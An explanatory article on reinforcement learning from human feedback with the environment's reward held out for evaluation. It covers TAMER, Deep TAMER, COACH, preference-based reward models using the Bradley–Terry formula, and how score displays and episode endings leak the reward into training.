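# Training on human feedback alone, with the environment's reward held out for evaluation

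## The training signal and the measure of success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving numbers that grade the results. At each step the agent is in some state (such as the layout of a game board, or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints) and picks an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, responds with a new state and a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. An episode is one complete run, such as one game, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return.

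In supervised learning, a program that learns to recognise cats gets the correct answer for every training photograph. An agent learning Tetris from the game's own score is never told which move was right. It gets only a count of the lines it has cleared, often long after the move that mattered. The reward therefore defines the task. The standard formalism, the Markov decision process (MDP), has six components (S, A, T, γ, D, R): the possible states, the possible actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, the discount factor, the distribution of starting states, and the reward function.

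Researchers ordinarily use R twice. During training it drives the changes to the policy. Afterwards they sum the same R over fresh episodes and report the total as the measure of how well the agent did. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, pulled the two uses apart. They gave the name "objective reward" to the function that stands for what the designer wants and "internal reward" to the one the agent maximises, and they described the usual practice of setting the two equal as confounding them. (DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, make a similar split with a performance function that the agent never observes.)

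An experiment by Sorg and colleagues shows why it matters to separate the training signal from the measure of success. A simulated bird hunts worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors, and the objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The bird cannot see a worm until it is standing on it. When the bird maximised the objective reward, it ate less than one worm per 100,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate about 600. With an internal reward that mostly favoured actions the bird had not tried recently, it ate about 7,450. A reward can therefore be a good measure of success even when an agent learns very badly from it. However, they found the internal reward by searching for the one that produced the most worms, so the objective reward still shaped the agent indirectly. Training on human feedback alone is meant to prevent this indirect influence too.

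### A decision process with its reward removed

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) removed the reward, R, from the six-item list that defines an MDP and called the result an MDP\R, read as "MDP without R". The term comes from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, whose agent had to infer a reward from an expert's demonstrations. In Knox and Stone's version, a human trainer watches the agent and sends positive or negative signals, for instance by pressing a button. The agent builds a model of those signals and picks the action the model rates highest. Knox and Stone define behaviour as correct "if and only if the human trainer deems it correct".

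A year later, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) explained in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* why the environment's reward function, R, was deleted from the problem. R alone determines which policy is optimal, so while it remains, the human is not the sole judge of good and bad. They also called the human's signal "reinforcement" to distinguish it from the environment's "reward".

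Deleting R from the learner's problem does not delete it from the computer, and the full experiment depends on that. It runs like this:

- The agent acts in the MDP\R. It receives states and no rewards.
- A labeller, the person who judges the agent's behaviour, supplies scores, comparisons or approval signals. A learning algorithm turns these into a policy, usually by way of a reward model, a network trained to predict the labeller's judgments.
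- The simulator goes on computing R. A logging routine adds up the values and stores the return where the researchers can read it and the learning algorithm cannot.

In this last role, R is the held-out reward. Many papers call it the "true" or "ground-truth" reward, which is unfortunate because it implies that R is right about the task whenever R and the labeller disagree.

In Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, the held-out measure was the number of lines cleared per game. Nine people trained agents; five were well versed in artificial intelligence and four had no background in computer science. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The trainers could see lines vanish on the screen, but this does not invalidate the experiment, because what they saw could reach the agent only through their own judgment.

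### Why hide a reward that exists

Researchers withhold the environment's reward during training because the method is meant for tasks that have no such reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, all of which come with rewards, but wrote that the ultimate purpose was to solve tasks without them. Such tasks are common. The usual example is driving, where a driver should stay on the road, avoid obstacles and make good time, but it is hard to specify how much of one to trade for another. Knox and Stone add the case of agents that serve people, where the correct policy can depend on whom the agent is serving.

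OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned to backflip from about 900 human judgments that took the evaluator less than an hour. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and found the resulting flip less elegant. There was no existing backflip score to hold out, so the team relied on games and standard robot tasks to test the method, where a failure would show up in the score.

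Evaluating agents with the environment reward also saves human time. The experiments of Christiano and colleagues with real labellers took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time each, just to train the agents. Having people grade every finished agent as well, for each variant of the algorithm and each repeat run, would multiply that time, and graders disagree with each other and their standards drift. A simulator computes the environment reward at every step with almost no extra computation and always gives the same behaviour the same reward.

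Holding out the environment's reward for evaluation also lets researchers compare the agent with agents trained on that reward. Knox and Stone found that human feedback taught much faster than the closest earlier Tetris learner, which had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. But their agent played far worse than a genetic algorithm that had reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. The trainers' opinions would not have revealed this gap, because most of them stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, when they did not think they could get the agent to play any better.

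### Two kinds of evaluation

Christiano and colleagues set out two ways to judge an agent trained without a reward. Their labellers watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds of behaviour, and said which they preferred. The quantitative evaluation starts from a definition. A reward function r *generates* a person's preferences if the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 whenever

r(o₁, a₁) + … + r(oₖ, aₖ), summed over clip 1, is greater than the same sum over clip 2,

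where o is what the agent observes at a step, a is the action it takes, and k is the number of steps in a clip. If r generates the labeller's preferences, an agent that has learned what the labeller wants ought to collect a high total of r. Researchers who know r can run the agent and read the total off.

Christiano and colleagues used qualitative evaluation for tasks where nobody has a reward function r, such as the backflip. They started from a goal in ordinary language, asked a human how well the behaviour fulfilled it, and published videos.

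All the quantitative claims depend on the condition that labellers rank every pair of clips as r does, however close the pair, without making mistakes or caring about anything r omits. Real labellers do not meet this condition. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, compared crowd-sourced preferences with the environment reward on two simulated running robots, using 2,000 pairs of segments for each. The crowd agreed with the reward's ranking on 73% of pairs for one robot and 64% for the other. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had eight people rate segments of robot behaviour, and the raters frequently gave different ratings to segments with similar environment returns.

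Labellers' random mistakes do not invalidate the quantitative evaluation, because they tend to cancel as comparisons accumulate. A labeller can violate the definition often and still point the agent in roughly the direction r does. Consistent differences between what the labeller and the reward take into account do not cancel. The standard robot tasks, for example, subtract reward for large torques (the turning forces at the joints), which labellers cannot see in a video. Christiano and colleagues took that term out of the reward in advance, changing the measure of success to fit what labellers could judge.

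Even when the environment reward r generates a labeller's preferences exactly, comparisons between clips of equal length cannot recover its scale or zero point. For any positive c and any b, the reward c·r + b generates the same preferences, because over clips of k steps it turns each sum Σr into cΣr + kb and leaves the order of the sums unchanged. Researchers therefore evaluate an agent by running its policy and computing r on what it does, rather than by comparing the reward model's predictions with the held-out reward value by value.

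A high held-out return is good evidence that the feedback taught the agent to do what r rewards, but a low return is harder to interpret, because learning may have failed or the labeller may have wanted something else.

### How far it resembles a test set

Holding out the environment's reward is like holding out a test set in supervised learning, where researchers set aside some labelled examples, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the held-out examples. The reward must likewise stay out of training, because a good result on a measure that has influenced training proves little.

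The held-out reward differs from a test set, which contains more labels of the same kind as the training labels. The reward is a different function from the one the labeller applies, and usually someone else wrote it, such as the designer of an Atari game. When people train agents on comparisons, the proper counterpart of a test set is a batch of comparisons kept back from the reward model. Researchers also use these; Bakshi and Bose, for example, kept back 10% of their pairs.

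Fresh comparisons from the labeller and the game score can disagree, and which one to trust depends on the case. OpenAI described an agent for the racing game Enduro that learned from human feedback to keep exactly level with other cars. Fresh comparisons from the same labeller would favour that agent, but it would get a low game score because the score measures a different task, passing cars.

Bakshi and Bose report a contrary case in which a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. One of them labelled 300 pairs of clips without seeing the environment reward, and the resulting reward model reached 0.97 accuracy on held-out pairs, the highest of any they trained. They then used it in a planner rather than to train a policy by reinforcement learning. At every step, the planner simulates 256 candidate action sequences and, when set to search hard, follows almost entirely the one the reward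 model scores highest. Despite the reward model's high accuracy, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs under hard search. In one recorded episode, the arm pulled in front of the handle without touching it. The simple imitation policy that supplied the planner's starting point opened the drawer in all 10 of its runs.

The two checks can disagree partly because they measure different behaviour. Held-out pairs come from the same pool of behaviour as the training pairs, while the held-out reward is measured on behaviour that an optimiser chose because the reward model scores it highly, which is where the model's mistakes are most likely to matter. Another of Bakshi and Bose's reward models for the drawer, trained on 500 simulated labels, was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return across the planner's candidates. A planner that searches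 afresh at every step is a harsher test than ordinary policy training, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary training. The two checks would still measure different behaviour, because a policy in training also moves away from the behaviour that people have already labelled.

### From TAMER to 2026

Between 2008 and 2017 the learner changed far more than the evaluation did. Knox and Stone fitted a linear model that predicted a trainer's approval from 22 hand-picked features of the Tetris board. Christiano and colleagues trained deep networks on Atari screens and robot joints, and replaced approval signals with comparisons of clips. In their benchmark experiments they still hid the environment's reward from the agent and plotted it to measure performance.

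Papers from 2026 also withhold the reward from the agent, often using the old notation. Kharyal and colleagues define an MDP\R, credit it to Abbeel and Ng, and measure performance with what they call the "(unobserved) environment reward function". In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), a reward that the agent never observes directly generates the preference labels in place of a person.

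Researchers now measure success in more varied ways. The return is still the usual choice, but *PrefMoE* (2026), which trains policies on a fixed collection of human preferences, reports a success rate for its robot-arm tasks, using the environment's own success-or-failure signal. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) evaluate the learned reward function directly. They rank 500 recorded runs once by the learned reward and once by the hidden one, then compute how closely the two rankings agree. The runs come from an agent trained on the hidden reward, which is permissible because they use the runs only for evaluation, not to learn the reward function.

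## How an agent learns from human judgments alone

A labeller can judge an agent live, by signalling approval or disapproval while it acts, or afterwards, by saying which recorded clip is better. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the framework behind Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, learns from live signals, while the method of Christiano and colleagues learns from comparisons. Both turn a limited number of judgments into a function that can score behaviour nobody has judged.

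### TAMER: predicting the trainer's approval

A TAMER agent treats the trainer's signals as samples of a hidden function H(s, a), the approval the trainer would give for action a in state s. It fits an estimate of that function, written Ĥ, by ordinary supervised learning. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, set the algorithm out as a loop that runs once per time step:

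1. The agent collects the trainer's signal h since the previous step. Trainers pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval.
2. If h is not zero, the agent subtracts its prediction from h and adjusts Ĥ to shrink the error. If h is zero it changes nothing, because a silent trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.
3. The agent reads the new state and computes Ĥ for every available action.
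4. It takes the action with the highest prediction. The simulator updates the environment reward, such as the count of lines cleared, and writes it to a log that no other step reads.

In Tetris, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features, w·f, and the adjustment is w ← w + α(h − w·f)f, where α is a small step size. Suppose the agent predicted 0.2 for a move and the trainer sent h = 1. The error is 0.8, so with α = 0.1 the weight on a feature with value 2 rises by 0.16. The features describe how a move changes the board, which the agent works out by looking one step ahead. It can do this because an MDP\R keeps the transition function and drops only the reward.

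Knox and Stone found that an agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted rating usually still explores, because a trainer who dislikes an action keeps lowering its predicted rating until another action ranks higher. Exploration can fail when the trainer does not know about a good action or cannot judge its value. The agent considers only immediate predicted approval, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken the long-run consequences into account.

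The agent behaves correctly as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in each state in the same order as H. Knox and Stone did not expect Ĥ to match H's values, because its predictions never reach them with small step sizes and only a few games of training.

### Matching delayed signals to actions

Tetris agents made less than one move per second, so trainers could respond to each move. In Knox and Stone's other task, Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has already taken another action by the time a trainer presses a key.

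To account for the trainer's delay, Knox and Stone spread each signal over the recent steps. They assumed a probability distribution for the delay and gave each step a credit equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. The credits for one signal add up to 1. For Mountain Car they used a uniform distribution between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, so a 150-millisecond step that falls wholly inside the window gets a credit of 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. The window starts at 0.2 seconds because people cannot respond faster than that.

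The trainers knew what the held-out reward was. Knox and Stone told them to aim for the highest total reward, which in Mountain Car meant reaching the top of the hill quickly, since the reward is −1 for every time step.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a deep network so that people could train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from the screen image. The agent's state was the two latest frames, which together contain 51,200 pixel values. A 15-minute session yields only about 1,000 feedback signals, far too few to train a deep network on that input from scratch. The team therefore first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on frames from random play, which required neither a trainer nor a score. They then froze the half that compresses the screen to 100 numbers and used human feedback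 to train only a small network on top of it, with one output for each of the four actions.

The loss for one step and one signal is

w · (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²,

where w is the probability that the signal refers to that step. Warnell and colleagues assumed a delay anywhere between 0.2 and 4 seconds, all equally likely. The game ran at about 20 steps per second, so each signal serves as a label for about 76 steps, each with a weight of about 0.013. A step that ended five seconds before the signal gets a weight of zero. If the trainer was reacting to one particular action, most of those 76 labels are wrong, and the method relies on the errors averaging out over many signals.

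Trainers sent a signal about once every 25 steps. To get more out of each one, Deep TAMER stores every signal, with all the steps it might refer to, in a feedback replay buffer. The network updates immediately on each new signal, so that the trainer can see an effect, and every 10 steps on a random sample from the buffer. Most updates therefore use stored feedback. As in TAMER, the agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ. Warnell and colleagues recorded the Bowling score to plot it against training time, but did not use it in the loss, the weights, the buffer or the choice of action.

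### COACH: feedback as a judgment of the current policy

TAMER and Deep TAMER both model the trainer's feedback as a function of the state and the action. If that feedback also depends on how well the agent has been doing, the function they are trying to learn changes as the agent's performance changes. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with online workers who trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells. The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour to be bad, alright or good in the first two episodes, depending on the worker's group. In the third, the dog took the same "alright" detour for everyone. Workers rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of that detour got an average rating of 9.8 from workers who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the alright dog and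 −10.8 from those who had seen the good one.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats a signal as an estimate of the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected return from following the policy straight away. The advantage of a good action shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts it, much as trainers tend to stop praising what an agent already does reliably. COACH does not build a model of the trainer. The signal directly scales a change to the policy, so approval makes the recent actions more likely and disapproval makes them less likely.

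MacGlashan and colleagues observed the difference on a real robot. Using TAMER, they trained it to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They then gave it a single reward for staying still, and it moved forward. The single reward was a weaker signal than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted reward for staying still below that for moving. Under COACH, any positive signal strengthens the behaviour.

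MacGlashan and colleagues argued that COACH converges to a local optimum if trainers signal the advantage. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with such feedback, and proved that a modified version converges. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to deep networks and trained agents in Minecraft with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. Their agent has no access to the environment's reward, "even if it exists and can be written down".

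### Learning from comparisons

COACH learns only while somebody is giving feedback, which is impractical for an Atari agent that needs thousands of hours of play. Christiano and colleagues instead used human judgments to train a reward model, which then scored all of the agent's play. Their labellers gave feedback on less than 1% of it. Three processes run side by side:

1. **Acting.** The policy plays, and the reward model r̂ gives each step a number, the predicted reward. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more predicted reward over the long run, unlike TAMER, which maximises only the next signal. The learner receives observations and predicted rewards. The simulator logs the true score for the researchers' graphs.
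2. **Asking.** The program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's play and shows them to a labeller, who picks one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The program stores both clips with the answer, and discards the pair if the labeller can't tell. It does not store the score earned in either clip.
3. **Fitting.** Supervised learning adjusts r̂ to predict the stored answers. It uses only the clips and the answers.

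Each Atari clip lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds, and contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query. Christiano and colleagues found that when clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. The model learned more from each longer clip, but less per frame. They chose roughly the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. They told the Atari contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip, which suits a reward model that adds up only the rewards within the clip.

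### From a choice to a number

A comparison says which clip is better but not by how much. To get numbers from such answers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Write R₁ and R₂ for the sums of predicted reward over the two clips. The probability that the labeller prefers clip 1 is

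P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Chess ratings work the same way: the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

The reward model trains on the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is

−[μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P)],

where (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the labeller chose clip 1, (0, 1) if they chose clip 2 and (½, ½) for a tie. This amounts to what *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls "logistic regression on reward differences".

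If the predicted sums are 2.0 and 1.0, then P = 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718) = 0.731. If the labeller chose clip 1, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If they chose clip 2, it is −log 0.269 = 1.313, and training moves the two sums closer together and eventually makes clip 2's sum larger. The label does not show which of the 25 steps led to the choice. As in Deep TAMER, the network has to learn this from many examples, by raising the reward of whatever tends to appear in the preferred clips.

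People occasionally press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Under the plain formula, such a slip can produce a large loss. If the sums differ by 10 and the labeller picks the wrong clip, the loss is about 10, and training will distort the model to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which changes the probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. This reduces the loss from the slip to about 3. In the earlier example, the probability falls from 0.731 to 0.708, and the loss for choosing clip 1 rises slightly, from 0.313 to 0.345.

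Christiano and colleagues also trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels, and averaged their normalised outputs. To choose which pairs to show the labeller, the program drew ten times as many as it needed and selected those on which the three models disagreed most. The researchers called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

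For each model, the program holds out 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, for validation. It adjusts the penalty on large network weights to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The check for overfitting therefore also uses human answers, not the game score.

### Why labelling continues during training

The labeller first compares examples of an untrained agent's behaviour. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 of their 5,500 comparisons at this stage. They trained the reward model on these before the policy began to learn, so that the policy would not settle on behaviour rewarded by an untrained model.

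The policy moves away from the behaviour in these early clips as it improves, so labelling continues, at a declining rate roughly proportional to 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000) after T frames of Atari play. The rate falls to half its initial value by 5 million frames and to a tenth by 45 million. The model trains only on the latest 3,000 labels, because older labels would otherwise far outnumber the few that show the agent's current behaviour.

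Christiano and colleagues tested the value of collecting labels throughout training by collecting them all at the start instead. The resulting reward models captured only part of the true reward, and in Pong some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any.

A drawback of this loop is that the reward changes while the policy is learning to maximise it, so the team chose reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate a shifting target. A predicted reward of 0.5 early in training also comes from a different function than a 0.5 late in training.

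### A reward with no fixed zero or unit

Predicted reward would be hard to interpret even if the model stopped changing, because under the Bradley–Terry formula, comparisons of equal-length clips cannot determine the reward's zero point. For the two 25-step clips with predicted sums of 2.0 and 1.0, adding 0.1 to every step's reward raises the sums to 4.5 and 3.5. The difference is still 1.0, so the probability stays at 0.731 and the loss at 0.313. If the second clip had only 15 steps, the sums would become 4.5 and 2.5, and the probability would rise to 0.881.

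Users of the Bradley–Terry model set the constant by convention, for instance by making all the scores sum to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

The labels fix the scale of the predicted rewards only relative to the labeller's consistency. If two clips' predicted rewards differ by 1, doubling every reward raises the probability of picking the better clip from 0.731 to 0.881. But a more general formula divides the difference R₁ − R₂ by a noise level τ, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model follows from fixing τ at 1. Multiplying the rewards and τ by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged, as *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out. One unit of predicted reward is therefore the gap at which this particular labeller picks the better clip 73% of the time. That gap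 may be a small difference in behaviour for a careful labeller and a large one for a careless labeller. If a labeller never contradicts the model's ranking, scaling the rewards up always lowers the loss, and only the penalty on large weights stops them growing.

Christiano and colleagues described the scale of the predicted rewards as "arbitrary". They shifted the rewards to a mean of zero and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. They chose 0.05 to keep the settings that worked for the real game reward.

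None of this has to harm training. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed how to compare what a source of data leaves undetermined about the reward function with what an application needs. If all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same best policy, someone who only wants that policy can use any of them. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes which policy is best, and neither does adding a constant to every step if all episodes have the same length.

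A reward model's predicted return does not show whether an agent plays well or badly. Two reward models that differ by 0.1 at every step agree on every comparison, but their returns differ by 100 over an episode of 1,000 steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a reward model "not an absolute measurement device" and recommends judging it by its accuracy on held-out pairs, the calibration of its probabilities and the behaviour it leads to. The held-out reward can measure that behaviour. Its zero and unit come from outside the learning process, so 66 lines of Tetris means the same thing for every agent and at every stage of training.

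Comparisons can also leave the ranking in doubt. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single number per clip explains all the choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the assumptions that real preferences often violate, along with the assumption that it makes no difference who is judging. If a labeller prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce the choices, and the model's poor fit reveals the problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a case that is harder to detect, in which people who compare texts habitually favour a familiar format or a concise answer. Their choices can fit the model perfectly and still reverse the ranking they would give if they thought carefully.

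### Learning a policy without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, plotted a reward model's predictions against the true reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that the model failed to capture the true reward's structure. Their alternative, DPPO, trains a network to predict only which of two segments of behaviour a person would prefer. This network labels pairs of segments from a large store of recorded behaviour, and the policy learns to choose actions closer to those in the preferred segment than to those in the other.

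DPPO's scoring rule has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with distances in place of rewards, so it has the same problem with constants. In the rule's basic form, a policy can move further from both segments by the same amount without changing its score. An and colleagues had to add a penalty on overall distance to correct this.

*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) trains a Q-function, the same Q(s, a) that appears in COACH's advantage. For a fixed policy, Q and the reward determine each other, because the reward is Q(s, a) minus the discounted value of the next state. The method puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits Q directly to the preferences. Adding a constant to the implied reward changes Q but not the predicted preferences, so Q could grow without limit during training. To prevent this, the method penalizes large implied rewards.

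### Forms in use in 2026

Comparisons are the standard form of feedback for language models. Fang and colleagues describe reward models that use the same formula as Christiano and colleagues' model, with a prompt and its response in place of a clip. They also describe direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the preferences without a separate reward model. Researchers use several forms of feedback in simulated control tasks. Kharyal and colleagues fit a reward model to ratings of single segments, while *PrefMoE* learns from a fixed collection of comparisons.

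*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) still uses the online loop. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss and the ensemble but adds a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. Until the label budget runs out, the agent uses this model to plan towards behaviour with high predicted reward or behaviour about which its models are uncertain. In the paper's pseudocode, the simulator returns a reward at every step, but the agent's memory stores only the state and the action. The experiments still use the environment's reward in one place, where a program consults it to answer the comparisons that would otherwise go to a person.

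## How the held-out reward can leak into training

A leak is any route other than the labeller's feedback by which information about the held-out reward affects training. Deleting the reward from the agent's inputs closes the most direct route, but the same information can still reach the agent through the screen image, when episodes end, the recordings it learns from, or the researcher's choice of settings. An agent can then score well on the held-out reward even if the human feedback taught it very little.

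A labeller can know the score, as Knox and Stone's trainers did, without causing a leak, because that knowledge reaches the agent only through the labeller's feedback.

### Scores on the screen

Atari games show the score on the screen, and the agent learns from the screen. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues took four consecutive frames as input, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. If the score is visible, the change in the digits from one frame to the next is the reward the player has just earned. A network that learned to read the digits could reproduce the game's reward function without learning anything about the game. It would still have to learn from the labeller's comparisons that a rising number is good, but that is much easier than learning what a missed ball or a sunk submarine is worth.

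Christiano and colleagues therefore painted the score area black in all seven of their games. In BeamRider, a shooting game, they also blanked out the count of enemy ships. In Enduro they blanked out the speedometer, because the game rewards passing other cars and a faster car tends to pass more of them. They removed or changed six parts of their method to see what each contributed, but none of these tests left the score visible, so it is unclear how much the masking mattered.

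Masking cannot remove everything that correlates with the score. In Breakout, the player earns points by breaking coloured blocks, so the gaps in the wall show roughly how many points the player has. Labellers need to see those gaps too. A researcher can blank out displays that only report progress, but has to leave the objects that are part of the game itself.

### Episodes that end early

In the standard pole-balancing task, CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The episode ends when the pole falls, or after 500 steps if it stays up. Suppose a reward model has learned nothing and gives every step the same predicted reward. The returns are:

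| Predicted reward per step | When the episode ends | Pole falls at step 20 | Pole stays up |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | at the fall, or at step 500 | 20 | 500 |
| −1 | at the fall, or at step 500 | −20 | −500 |
| +1 | always at step 500 | 500 | 500 |
| −1 | always at step 500 | −500 | −500 |

In the first row, an agent that maximises its return learns to balance the pole without any feedback. In the second, it learns to drop the pole as soon as possible. The effect remains with discounting. With γ = 0.99, the returns in the first row become 18.2 and 99.3. With a fixed horizon, where every episode lasts the same number of steps, the simulation continues after the pole falls. Both behaviours then get the same return, so the agent needs feedback to learn which to prefer.

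According to the documentation for the open-source library imitation, which implements algorithms that learn from demonstrations and preferences, reward learning in CartPole "can be solved by learning a single bit: the sign of the reward". The same is true of Mountain Car, where the right sign is negative because the episode ends when the car reaches the top of the hill.

Episodes that can end early are a particular problem for methods that learn from comparisons, because comparisons of equal-length clips do not determine the zero point of the predicted reward. That zero point affects whether the agent tries to prolong an episode or cut it short. Shifting the predicted rewards to a mean of zero sets the zero point by a convention unrelated to the task.

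Kostrikov and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning), which trains a network called a discriminator to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's and rewards the agent for behaviour that looks like the expert's. The reward for each step is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that the expert produced that step. A discriminator stuck at D = ½ gives a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the robot does. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report that an agent trained on this constant reward reached a score of 1,000, about a third of the expert's. Hopper's own reward includes a bonus of 1 for each step the robot stays up. A robot that stood still for a full episode of 1,000 steps, the maximum, would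 therefore score about the same.

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tiny tasks to isolate the effect. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to keep going in the first and stop at once in the second. The researchers trained three implementations of GAIL on demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+.

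All three implementations were supposed to be the same algorithm. Many programs of this kind give the final state a value of zero, so ending an episode early lowers the agent's total learned reward if its rewards are mostly positive and raises it if they are mostly negative. On a benchmark where longer episodes score better, the first two implementations would seem to imitate better than the third for a reason unrelated to imitation.

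The bias also shows up in full-sized tasks. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. The reward −log(1 − D), which is always positive, did much better than the alternatives on the five tasks where episodes vary in length and longer ones are associated with better behaviour. The advantage disappeared when they added an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode would have ended and which can have its own learned reward. According to the documentation of the imitation library, this correction removes the bias towards one sign but only lets all algorithms exploit the leak equally, because the designer's choice of when to end an episode still carries information about the task.

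Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes. Some of their robot tasks normally end when the robot falls over. The researchers let these episodes continue and instead added a penalty for falling to the environment reward, and the agent had to learn about that penalty from feedback. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended, so it experienced one continuous episode even though the game still restarted.

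By default, the imitation library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, the related method AIRL, or the method of Christiano and colleagues on episodes of varying length. The check does not apply to behavioural cloning, which learns to copy the expert's action in each state, or to DAgger, a variant that collects more expert labels during training. These methods learn from individual steps and never add up rewards over an episode. TAMER should be safe for a similar reason, since its agent maximises only the next predicted approval.

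Users can override the error, and the documentation lists three situations where that may be appropriate:

- They want to study the bias itself, for instance by comparing fixed and variable horizons.
- They only want to test that the code runs.
- The ending reveals something trivial and the task is hard. A robot hand learning to solve a Rubik's cube gets little help from an episode that ends when the robot falls over. Users should still disclose the leak.

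A fixed horizon slows ordinary reinforcement learning, because after a fall the agent spends more time in states where nothing it does matters any more. But it also allows agents to learn more than one goal in the same environment. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, changed CartPole so that every episode lasts 200 steps and the pole can swing below the track. From the same 1,000 recordings of random behaviour, they used preferences to train one agent to balance the pole and two others to spin it like a windmill, one in each direction. An agent could not have learned to spin the pole in the standard version, which ends the episode at the fall. The balancing agent kept the pole up and the cart in view for an average of 111 of the 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings.

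### Worlds designed for one goal

Even with a blank score and a fixed horizon, the design of a game can reveal its goal. Shah, Wild and colleagues note that in many Atari games an agent gets stuck or dies unless it takes the actions that lead to winning. An agent driven only by curiosity seeks out situations it cannot yet predict. New screens usually lie further into the game, and the agent has to take those same actions to reach them, so it tends to get a high score without ever receiving a reward.

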